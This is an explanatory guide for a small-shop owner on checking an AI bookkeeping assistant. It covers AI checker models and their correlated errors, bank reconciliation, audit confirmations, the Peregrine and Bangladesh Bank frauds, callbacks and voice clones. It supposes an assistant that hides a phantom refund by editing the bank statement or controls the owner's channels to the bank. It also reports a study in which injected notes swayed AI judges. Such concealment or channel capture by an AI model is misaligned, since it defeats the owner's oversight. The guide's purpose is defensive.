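A second AI is still an attractive checker. It can run every night, go through the whole inbox instead of a sample, and cost far less than an accountant.

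Recent AI checkers can also be accurate. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker called Sauron on the work of AI personal assistants, using 637 pairs of episodes, each with a clean version and a version with an inserted fault. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on only 2% of the clean versions. In a related test it cost about $3 per episode. Sauron's developers ran these tests themselves on simulated data and chose the kinds of fault, but few shop owners would find 97% of the errors in an assistant's work on their own.

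High accuracy already reduces false agreement, because it lowers p₂. The remaining worry is ρ.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this with 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, drawing 50 at a time to the same question. Agreement among the answers was a weak sign that they were right, with a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

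Models from different companies share many mistakes, so using a different model helps less than it may seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

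Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the models were related, so a customer who bought both for a second opinion would have had no way of knowing how closely their errors matched.

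These figures may overstate the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and because a mistake in the answer key can cause two good models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer. But shared errors can distort checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

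*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern in a practical task. Three models classified why students were struggling in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the answers human experts had agreed on. Someone who saw only the agreement among the models would have overestimated how reliable the classifications were.

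### Does a different model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's verdict both from its text output and from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

With the outputs adjusted to accept claims as often as the probes did, two models' outputs both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two models' probes. The rate fell mainly because the probes were more accurate, which reduced the chance term, p₁·p₂, from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points. The probes were no more independent than the outputs, as the correlation term barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7 points.

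Gorbett and colleagues then used the probes to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, which limited the benefit of lowering the correlation. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

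Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, having them judge both their own solutions and other models' solutions. They measured how much more accurate the approved solutions were than the solver's answers overall, so if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its approved answers are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked work from other model families. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work, but not their own.

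The two studies tested checkers under different conditions. Lu and colleagues let the checker reason about the solution before giving a verdict, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a careful checker can redo the work. Gorbett and colleagues switched off reasoning, used only open-weight models, and tested fixed claims instead of another model's writing. A strong model from another family is therefore a sensible choice for checking the arithmetic in the Friday report, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether the bank rejected a payment.

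### A test for shared contradictions

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, which the owner doesn't know. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution called the *consistency floor*. They ask each model separately about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the owner can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

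Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model gives a consistent answer, which looks the same as a correct one.

The owner could ask two assistants separately whether the supplier's invoice "was paid" and whether it "is still unpaid". If both accept both statements, she should trust neither. If both accept "paid" and reject "unpaid", she learns little, because two assistants with the same out-of-date bank data would do that too. On three of Gorbett and colleagues' four sets of paired claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their outputs were false, and the floor could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of this.

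### What a second reviewer adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more direct comparison for reviewing finished work. An AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Either the same model in a new session or a model from another company then looked for the errors.

Two reviews by the original model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by the original model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The second model helped, but part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did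 no better than the original model in a new session.

Even the best pair missed 65 errors. The original model missed 94 in its single review and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 54. With these counts, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.31, close to the 0.3 in the worked example.

Song also asked the original model for a second pass in the same session. This did significantly worse than a review in a new session, which is another reason not to rely on asking a model to double-check its work. However, the whole experiment was small, and all the material was in Korean. Song worked alone and used an unaudited program to determine which errors each reviewer had found, and some of the original model's records can't be verified.

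### Reading the report or reading the records

So far the second AI has mostly had the same material as the first. For the shop owner, the second AI's access to information matters more. If she gives it only the Friday report, it can notice figures that don't add up, but it can't detect a plausible false balance. If it can log in to the bank itself, it can compare the $18,400 with the bank's record.

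Sanayei and colleagues compared five AI checkers that differed in this way. The checkers graded 100 episodes in which an assistant handled requests such as "audit my subscriptions" using simulated personal data. People had already judged whether the assistant met each of 2,586 requirements. Each checker's F1 score combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

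With the same underlying model, the checker that saw only the assistant's final response scored 0.65. Three of the four that could inspect the data afterwards scored between 0.92 and 0.96. The fourth scored 0.52, so access to the data helps only if the checker uses it well.

In one episode, the assistant replied "Done—report updated" to a request about February spending. The report it saved gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved came to $1,832.48. Someone reading only the reply could not have detected the discrepancy. The same limitation may help explain why Advani's AI judges, which had only the conversations, were so poor at spotting false success.

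Some checks don't need AI once the records are available. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of software tests for AI agents, ordinary code that read each application's exact state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks. An AI judge that worked from the agent's recorded steps matched the human verdicts on 95. A few lines of code could also compare the balance in the Friday report with the balance at the bank, and that code would share few of an AI model's mistakes.

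The assistant's log is useful too, but it records the assistant's side of events. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) used the same AI model as a judge to look for harm that agents had caused, and varied only what it could see. The judge that read the log and the judge that inspected the affected systems missed different cases. Combining their separate verdicts caught more harm than either judge did alone, and more than a single judge with access to both kinds of evidence, though acting on an alarm from either judge also means more false alarms. The owner can therefore gain independence by changing the evidence, even with the same model.

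### Keeping the second AI independent

Access to the records doesn't guarantee that a checker will trust them over what it has already read. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools to inspect an agent's work, along with a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed it. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had got right without it. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then marked the work as failed because the note said it was incomplete. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note.

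Brown and colleagues found a weaker effect when the claim was attributed to another AI instead of an expert, so an assistant's report may have less influence than an expert's note. On four of the five datasets, it was also easier to make a judge reject good work than approve bad work. Still, the precaution is easy, so the second AI should get the balance from the bank and write it down before it sees the Friday report.

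The owner should also set up the second AI herself, with its own read-only bank login. If both assistants get their balances through the same Plaid connection, one outage can leave them both with the same outdated balance. The second AI's answers should also reach her directly. If it emails her a warning and the first AI manages her inbox, the first AI can miss, summarise or delete the warning.

This arrangement would catch a misread balance, a failed connection on the first assistant's side, or a payment it reported but never made. It might not catch the email forged in the supplier's name. If both assistants read that email and find a $6,200 payment to the account it names, they will agree that the invoice is paid, and the owner won't learn of the mistake until the supplier contacts her.

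## How does bank reconciliation expose a false balance, and when does it fail?

The shop owner's best evidence about her balance is the bank's own record. Bookkeepers use that record for *reconciliation*, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same account and explaining every difference. Reconciliation takes only simple arithmetic, and it can catch errors the owner would never have thought to ask about.

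The shop's *ledger*, which the assistant now keeps, lists the money the shop has received and paid. The bank's *statement* lists the money that went into and out of the account. The assistant might enter a refund when a supplier promises it, while the bank enters it only when the money arrives. Because the two records are based on different evidence, a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

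The two balances seldom agree on a given day, even when nobody has made a mistake. A *deposit in transit* is money the shop has recorded and paid in but the bank has not yet added to the account. An *outstanding cheque* is one the shop has written and recorded but the recipient has not yet cashed. The bank may also have charged a fee that the shop hasn't recorded. Reconciliation accounts for these harmless differences, and any difference that remains needs another explanation.

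### A worked example

Suppose that at the end of a busy month the ledger shows $51,650 and the statement shows $48,200, a gap of $3,450. The owner reconciles them as follows:

1. She checks that this statement starts from the balance at which the last one ended.
2. She ticks off every entry that appears in both records for the same amount.
3. She lists the ledger entries that are missing from the statement. These are $2,400 of takings that she paid in on the last evening of the month, $1,900 of cheques written that week, and a $2,900 refund from a supplier, dated the 9th.
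4. She lists the statement entries that are missing from the ledger. There is only one, a $50 bank fee.
5. She adjusts the statement for the deposit and the cheques, and the ledger for the fee.

| Bank's side | Amount | Shop's side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement balance | $48,200 | Ledger balance | $51,650 |
| Plus deposit in transit | $2,400 | Less bank fee | $50 |
| Less outstanding cheques | $1,900 | | |
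| Adjusted balance | $48,700 | Adjusted balance | $51,600 |

The two sides still differ by $2,900, the amount of the refund. The assistant recorded the refund when the supplier emailed to say it was on its way, but the money never arrived. The owner therefore has $48,700, not $51,600, and she knows which supplier to call.

She had to use some judgement, because the refund could also have been a deposit in transit. But a bank transfer usually takes a few days at most, and this one was three weeks old. If she had accepted it as a deposit in transit, the bank's side would have come to

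48,200 + 2,400 + 2,900 − 1,900 = 51,600

and the account would have balanced perfectly. So if the assistant reports only that "the account reconciles", the owner hasn't learned much. She also needs the list of items that it used to make the two sides agree. A real deposit in transit shows up at the bank within days, so she can look at the following week's transactions to see whether it did. An item that stays on the list month after month is probably a mistake, or a way of hiding one.

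### What reconciliation cannot find

Reconciliation doesn't show whether a payment should have been made. If the assistant acts on the forged supplier email, the ledger and the statement both show $6,200 going out, so the entries match. They also match if the shop pays a genuine invoice twice and records both payments. Preventing such payments requires a check before the money leaves, such as a call to the supplier or a second person's approval. The next section covers these checks.

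Bank reconciliation can also miss errors that cancel out. If the ledger includes a $2,900 refund that never came and leaves out a $2,900 customer payment that did, the balances agree. Matching individual entries would catch this, because the refund would be missing from the bank statement and the payment from the ledger. But it wouldn't catch two errors that cancel out within a single entry. Suppose the shop deposits the day's takings from two tills together, and its records overstate one till's sales by $80 and understate the other's by $80. The entry still matches the bank statement because the total is correct.

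Reconciliation can't find anything that is false in both records or missing from both. If an employee pockets the cash from a sale without ringing it up, neither the ledger nor the bank statement shows the sale.

Software can create this problem by accident. Many accounting programs download transactions from the bank. If the assistant builds the ledger from that download, the owner is comparing the bank's record with a copy of itself. A ledger made this way would never have contained the phantom refund, but it would contain any mistake the bank made. The comparison works only if the ledger entries come from the shop's own documents, such as invoices and till receipts.

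### Why the bookkeeper should not also fetch the statement

Now suppose that the assistant keeps the ledger and also downloads the statement for the owner. It can hide the missing refund by adding one line to the statement, which raises the closing balance from $48,200 to $51,100. Then

51,100 + 2,400 − 1,900 = 51,600

and the two sides agree. A dishonest human bookkeeper could do the same with a PDF editor.

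The assistant could also produce this result without being dishonest. If it can't open the statement, it might fill in the missing figures from its own ledger. Or it might misread an amount once and use the misread figure on both sides. Either way, both records come from the assistant, so their agreement shows only that the assistant is consistent.

Accountants deal with this by giving the two jobs to different people, a practice called *segregation of duties*. One person keeps the books, and someone else gets the statement from the bank and checks the comparison. In a small firm with one bookkeeper, the second person is often the owner, who receives the bank's envelopes unopened.

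The shop owner can follow the same rule and still leave the tedious matching of hundreds of entries to the assistant. She can open the bank's app on her own phone, find the closing balance for the statement date, and compare it with the statement balance in the assistant's reconciliation. If both are $48,200, the assistant can't have inflated the closing balance. The $2,900 then has to appear somewhere in the list of outstanding items, which is short enough for her to read. She can check in the app whether any large deposit on that list has arrived.

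### How auditors confirm a balance

When a client holds both the ledger and the statements, an auditor can use *confirmation*, a statement obtained directly from a third party, such as a bank.

The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It replaced an older standard, partly because some auditors had failed to follow the old one. The PCAOB's notice in the Federal Register (2023) mentions enforcement cases over the duty to keep control of the confirmation process, among other things.

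Under the new standard, the auditor must choose what to confirm, make sure the request is properly addressed, send it directly to the bank, and receive the reply directly from the bank. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again. If no second reply comes, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered, even if the company's copy looks genuine. The standard also lists signs that someone may have intercepted a reply, such as the reply coming from a different address than the one on the request or not identifying who is answering.

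The wording of the request also affects how reliable the evidence is. An auditor can ask "Is the balance $48,200?" or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that fewer people answer a blank form, but that it may produce more reliable evidence. This is presumably because someone in a hurry can agree with a printed figure without looking it up. A *negative confirmation*, which asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, is much weaker evidence. The auditor can't rely on it alone, because silence might mean that the figure is right or that nobody read the letter. The owner gets the same weak evidence from an assistant that promises to "let you know if anything looks off."

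Many auditors now send requests through an electronic service instead of by post. The auditor must find out whether the service has effective protection against interception and alteration, and whether the company being audited could override it, for example because it owns part of the service. If the company could override it, the auditor may not use the service. The same test would rule out a second AI whose settings the shop's first assistant can change.

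Under the standard, an auditor can check cash without sending a request, by "directly accessing information maintained by a knowledgeable external source". The standard gives the example of viewing the account on the bank's secure website. So when the owner checks her balance in the bank's app, she is using a method that auditors can use for companies far larger than hers.

The international counterpart is *ISA 505*. Australia's standard-setter, AUASB, publishes a conforming version that similarly requires the auditor to keep control of the requests, including any follow-ups, and to include return details so that replies go directly to the auditor. Unlike the American standard, its requirements do not mention direct access to the bank's records.

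If a client won't let the auditor write to the bank, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, consider whether the refusal points to fraud, and look for other evidence. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must report it to the people who oversee the company's management and consider how it affects the audit opinion.

### Peregrine Financial Group

Peregrine was a brokerage in Cedar Falls, Iowa, that traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date) for its customers. US law required it to keep the customers' money in separate accounts that it could not use for itself. Its founder and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf Sr., stole from one of these accounts, at U.S. Bank, for about twenty years.

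The bank mailed its statements to Wasendorf personally. Within hours he had made a counterfeit with a scanner, Photoshop and a printer, and he gave it to the accounting department as the original. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* (2012) quotes his signed confession: "No one else ever saw an actual U.S. Bank statement." According to Investment Executive, he admitted in his plea agreement that he left his secret withdrawals off the forged statements and inflated the balances.

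The accounting staff reconciled the account every day and every month. The withdrawals were missing from their ledger because nobody had told the staff about them, and from the statement because Wasendorf had removed them. The futures industry's self-regulatory body, the National Futures Association (NFA), was also deceived. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), the NFA's president told a Senate committee that the firm's reconciliations were false to the extent that they relied on forged bank records.

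At Peregrine, the accounting department kept the books and somebody else received the bank statements. Separating these jobs protects an honest owner from a dishonest bookkeeper, but at Peregrine the owner was the thief. The staff could have exposed him only by getting a statement directly from the bank.

#### The post office box

Wasendorf fooled even the regulators who tried to check his balances with the bank. *Peregrine Financial Group* (Peterson, 2014) describes how, in 2006, he rented PO Box 706 in Cedar Falls and began printing it on the forged statements in place of the bank's return address. Regulators thought the box belonged to the bank and sent their requests there. He collected the requests, filled in false balances and posted them back.

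The address did not look suspicious. Roth testified that banks often use post office boxes to handle the volume of confirmation requests, and that the NFA had taken this address from what appeared to be a letter from U.S. Bank.

Peregrine's outside auditor, an accountant who worked alone, was deceived in the same way. The CFTC (2013), the federal agency that regulates futures trading, later barred her from practising before it. It found that she had relied on Peregrine's accounting staff to prepare the confirmation request and identify the recipient. They gave her the form and an envelope, and she herself posted it to Wasendorf's box. She also failed to notice that Wasendorf alone controlled the account and its reporting, which the CFTC considered a serious weakness in the firm's controls.

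After the collapse, the NFA commissioned an independent review of its audits. The review found that some of the NFA's own auditors also didn't know that only Wasendorf saw the original statements (quoted in Finberg, 2013, *NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back*).

#### A true answer that nobody used

The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against U.S. Bank, alleges that regulators received the true balance in May 2011. By the complaint's account, a confirmation form from the NFA reached a real employee of the bank, even though it gave Wasendorf's box as the bank's address. She filled in the true balance, $7.1 million, and returned the form to the NFA, but she also told Wasendorf about it and gave him a copy. He then sent the NFA a falsified version showing $218,650,550, about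 31 times as much.

The NFA now had two figures for the same balance, more than $211 million apart. According to Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a brokerage's blog, the independent review found that the NFA's field supervisor never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents. The junior auditor who handled the form accepted the "corrected" copy without question, assuming that the supervisor would deal with it. According to the blog, the review also found that many of the auditors were inexperienced and that their working environment did not encourage questions.

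Under the current American standard, the second form should have prompted a call to the bank. But the standard would not have helped an auditor who didn't compare the figures. An independent answer is useful only if someone reads it and knows what to do when it conflicts with the usual one. If the shop owner sees $12,200 in the bank's app and the assistant then sends her a plausible explanation for its own figure of $18,400, she is in the junior auditor's position and should ask the bank about the difference.

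#### How the fraud ended

In June 2012 the NFA began another examination of Peregrine and told the firm's staff it was moving to electronic confirmations. Requests would now reach the bank through a web service the regulator had chosen, instead of by post to an address on Peregrine's paperwork. Wasendorf had to authorise this, and did so on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving the signed confession.

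Peregrine had reported about $380 million in customer funds, just over half of it at U.S. Bank. The NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million. The NFA also asked about the balances it had confirmed by post in 2010 and 2011, and learned that both had been inflated.

*An Empire Built On A Lie* (Sanchez and Dunne, 2017) credits electronic confirmation with uncovering the fraud. That is fair, although in Roth's chronology the bank manager gave the decisive figure by phone. The NFA could have exposed Wasendorf years earlier with any direct question to the bank, provided it had found the bank's address itself and believed the answer.

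In Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*, the founder of the confirmation service said that Wasendorf had resisted using it for months and that such resistance is a warning sign of fraud. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but ISA 505 treats a refusal in much the same way.

By then Wasendorf had taken more than $215 million. Over 24,000 customers had money with the firm when it failed, and two years later those who traded on US exchanges had recovered only 37% of theirs, according to Peterson. Wasendorf received a 50-year prison sentence.

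#### Which part of the channel he captured

U.S. Bank's own record of the balance was correct throughout, but Wasendorf controlled communication between the bank and the people who relied on it. He opened the mail before the accounting staff saw it. He also controlled the address to which the regulators and the auditor wrote, so even letters they posted themselves went to him.

The CFTC complaint alleges that he also told the bank to discuss the account with nobody at Peregrine except himself and his personal assistant. The bank's computer system contained a note that he had asked for "no account balance confirmations" for the account. A suspicious employee who rang the bank might therefore have learned nothing.

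An AI assistant can be in the same position as Wasendorf. If it manages the owner's contacts, opens her post as scanned images and drafts her letters to the bank, it already handles every step he had to take control of. An error in the contact list would be enough to send her question to the wrong place.

After the collapse, the NFA proposed a rule that would give regulators view-only access to brokers' customer accounts, so they could look up a balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank. Roth also described a planned program that would compare each bank's daily figures with the broker's and raise an alert for any material difference. This is still reconciliation, but the bank's figures go directly to the person checking.

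Electronic confirmation has its own weaknesses. Bloxham (2012), in *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day*, pointed out that hackers might attack a confirmation service, that one company dominated the business, and that no regulator formally oversaw it. If many auditors depend on one service, a single break-in could falsify all their confirmations. The American rule that auditors must examine such services addresses part of the problem, but its effect depends on how well they examine them.

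### When software changes what the account holder sees

Wasendorf had to forge each document by hand. Malicious software can alter a record as the account holder looks at it, even on the bank's real website.

In August 2009, a program called URLZone stole money from customers of several German banks and showed them false balances. The security firm Finjan read the program's instructions and statistics on the criminals' unprotected server. According to Elinor Mills's CNET story *New Banking Trojan Steals Data*, the program infected a customer's computer, waited for the customer to log in to the bank, and sent a transfer through the open session. It then removed the theft from the list of transactions on the screen and displayed the balance that the account would have had without it. Dark Reading's *New Trojan Evades Banks' Anti-Fraud Systems* reports one case in which the thieves took €8,576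 and the screen showed a transfer of €53.94. In total, they stole the equivalent of about $438,000 in 22 days.

The bank's record was correct, and only the display on the infected computer was false. A customer could discover the theft by logging in from a clean computer or using a cash machine. Otherwise, the first sign might be the bank refusing a payment for lack of funds. The shop owner would run a similar risk if she read the bank's website in a browser the assistant controlled.

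The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 involved a similar deception on a larger scale. The bank kept an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Thieves broke into the bank's computers and ordered transfers of about $951 million. The New York Fed blocked most of them, but $81 million went to the Philippines, and most of that was never recovered.

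Security researchers at BAE Systems concluded that the thieves had also altered the bank's own records of what it had sent. In Reuters' *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016), they describe a program that could delete outgoing transfer requests from the bank's database, intercept incoming confirmations, and change the balances in the logs. It also interfered with the bank's printer, so the printouts could not reveal the transfers either. BAE had found the program in an online malware collection and had not examined the bank's servers, where Bangladeshi police had not found it at the time. But the program contained detailed information about the bank, and someone had uploaded it from Bangladesh.

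On the morning of Friday 5 February, an official found the printer tray empty. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he said in a police complaint (Insurance Journal, 2016). Staff could not print the messages manually until Saturday. The messages included queries from the New York Fed about dozens of payment orders for which the bank's own system showed no debits. This outside record revealed the theft through the kind of unexplained mismatch that reconciliation looks for.

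The Fed started asking about the payments on Thursday, but only through SWIFT, and the thieves had sabotaged the bank's system so that the messages did not get through. When the staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, they had no other working way to reach New York. Das and Spicer found in a Reuters investigation that the staff took an email address and phone and fax numbers from the Fed's website, but the Fed monitored these only on weekdays. The Fed later set up a 24-hour telephone line for its account holders.

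## How do callbacks and two-person approval protect messages and payments?

Reconciliation can't expose the forged supplier email, so the shop owner has to catch it before paying. Businesses mainly use two controls for this. A *callback* means verifying a request by contacting the supposed sender at a number or address already on file. *Two-person control* is a rule that an action takes two people to complete.

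### Business email compromise

The forged email is an example of *business email compromise*, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier, colleague or executive and asks a business to send money or change the account it pays. The criminal may write from a lookalike address or break into the real mailbox and use that. An intruder there can read invoices, wait until one falls due, and answer any questions the customer emails back.

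The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, which also notes that the FBI can count only reported crimes. Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, and these made up about 1% of the losses. The true share is probably higher, because a victim usually can't tell whether AI wrote an email, but the fraud also works without AI.

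The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) shows how common the attempts are. The association surveyed 465 treasury practitioners, who manage cash and payments for US organisations. In 2025, 74% of the organisations experienced business email compromise, and 39% were still receiving genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. Among the smaller organisations that lost money to payment fraud of any kind, 24% recovered none of it, so it's much better to stop a fraudulent payment than to try to recover the money afterwards.

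### How to make a callback

Suppose the supplier's email says that it has changed banks and gives a new account for the $6,200. The owner can check this in five steps:

1. She pauses the payment. The email may say that it's urgent, but a real supplier can usually wait a day.
2. She finds the supplier's phone number in a record made before the email arrived, such as the original contract or last year's paper invoice.
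3. She dials the number herself and asks for someone who handles the supplier's accounts.
4. She asks that person to state the bank details, without first reading out the ones in the email, much as an auditor can leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in.
5. She writes down the date, the number she rang and where she found it, the person's name, and the details they gave.

If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold.

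The most important part of a callback is using a phone number obtained before the email arrived. A thief who writes the email also chooses the number in its signature. To answer a call to the number on last year's invoice, the thief would have to take over the supplier's phone line as well as its mailbox.

### How well do callbacks work?

Nearly all the organisations in the survey make callbacks, and the people who use them rate them more highly than any of the other measures the survey covered. These are five of the eight:

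| Measure | Organisations that use it | Users who rate it "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| A policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Senior sign-off for payments above a certain size | 94% | 52% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

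These ratings are the respondents' opinions. The survey didn't compare losses with and without callbacks, and since 94% of organisations use them, few remain for comparison. Respondents also couldn't account for fraud that got past a callback unnoticed. The 74% figure for business email compromise doesn't prove that callbacks fail, because it includes unsuccessful attempts. The better argument for callbacks is that a thief who controls a mailbox usually doesn't control the phone.

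One respondent described a callback that failed. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details to the company. The accounts staff rang the number in the email to confirm them, so they presumably spoke to the fraudster or an accomplice. Only luck kept the next two payments from the fraudster. The first went to the real client because the company's system had failed to update the details properly. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudster's account could not accept wires. The staff spoke to the real client only after that.

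Those staff could honestly have recorded that they had confirmed the details by phone, but the call was an in-band check.

A phone number in the company's own records can also be unsafe. A thief might email a new phone number in March and new bank account details in April, so a change of phone number needs a callback to the old one. A criminal can also take over a real number. In the survey, 36% of organisations reported fraudulent texts from a known number on a compromised device. In a *SIM swap*, a criminal persuades a phone company to move someone's number to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, far fewer than about business email compromise. Speaking to someone is therefore safer than texting, and for a large payment the owner could ring the supplier's main office line instead of a mobile.

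### Cloned voices and faces

Recognising a voice used to give people some assurance of who was speaking. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK and said the firm had to carry out a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

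The colleagues were *deepfakes*, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee had been suspicious at first but set those doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reports. According to Dezeen, the fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

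The same fraudsters were behind both the message and the video conference, though the conference may have looked like a check on the message because it had several witnesses. Contacting headquarters later revealed the fraud, and would also have revealed it before the first transfer. Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised its internal systems, so the phone numbers in its directory were probably correct.

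#### Can people recognise a clone?

Most people can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people, using two short recordings of each. Listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same person thought they were the same speaker about 80% of the time. When other listeners judged whether a single voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

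A newer study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), found that clones were less convincing, though they did nearly as well as real recordings. Its 1,290 listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one speaker. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, which probably made them harder to match.

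Most of these trials used voices the listeners didn't know. There is less evidence on familiar voices, but it suggests that a clone of a supplier the shop owner has known for years could still fool her. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as fake in only 37% of cases.

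The largest of these studies by number of listeners, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), also shows people becoming more suspicious of real voices. In an online game, 1,768 people judged single clips. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar 2021 study, but only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. They did worst on fakes from commercial voice systems, identifying 61.3%.

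These figures show how little the owner learns from a voice that sounds real. The players accepted 64.1% of the real clips and 38.7% of the commercial fakes. Suppose one in ten calls about new bank details is fake. If she judges as well as the players did, the chance that a call is fake after she decides it sounds real is

(0.10 × 0.387) / (0.10 × 0.387 + 0.90 × 0.641) ≈ 0.063

or about 6%, down from 10%. A software detector would help more. Müller and Choong's own was right 94.5% of the time, although they note that detectors often do badly on voice systems they haven't met before. And even a perfect detector would pass a thief who rang up and spoke in an ordinary human voice.

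#### Why it matters who places the call

A thief with a perfect clone of the supplier's voice can call the owner and make the supplier's number appear on her screen. If she hangs up and dials the number from last year's invoice, the phone network connects her to whoever has that line, and the clone is useless unless the thief can answer it. So she doesn't have to judge the voice. Wrongly suspecting a real supplier also does little harm, because the supplier will pick up when she rings back.

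Cloned voices are still a small part of payment fraud. The Association for Financial Professionals reports that 70% of organisations that experienced such fraud named fraudulent email as a source, while 7% named deepfake attempts.

### Shared passcodes

Sometimes the owner can't call back, for example because her business partner says he has lost his phone and is calling from a stranger's. A passcode they agreed on in person can help. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion recommends one for every family. This is sensible advice, but nobody seems to have measured how many frauds passcodes stop.

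The person making the request should say the passcode, because if the owner says it first, she gives it to whoever is calling. The passcode also has to stay out of any email, text or note that the assistant can read, since a thief could get it by breaking into her accounts or tricking the assistant into revealing their contents. If the assistant transcribes her calls, she should agree on a new passcode after each use. A passcode only helps to identify the caller, so her partner could know it and still be passing on bank details from a forged email.

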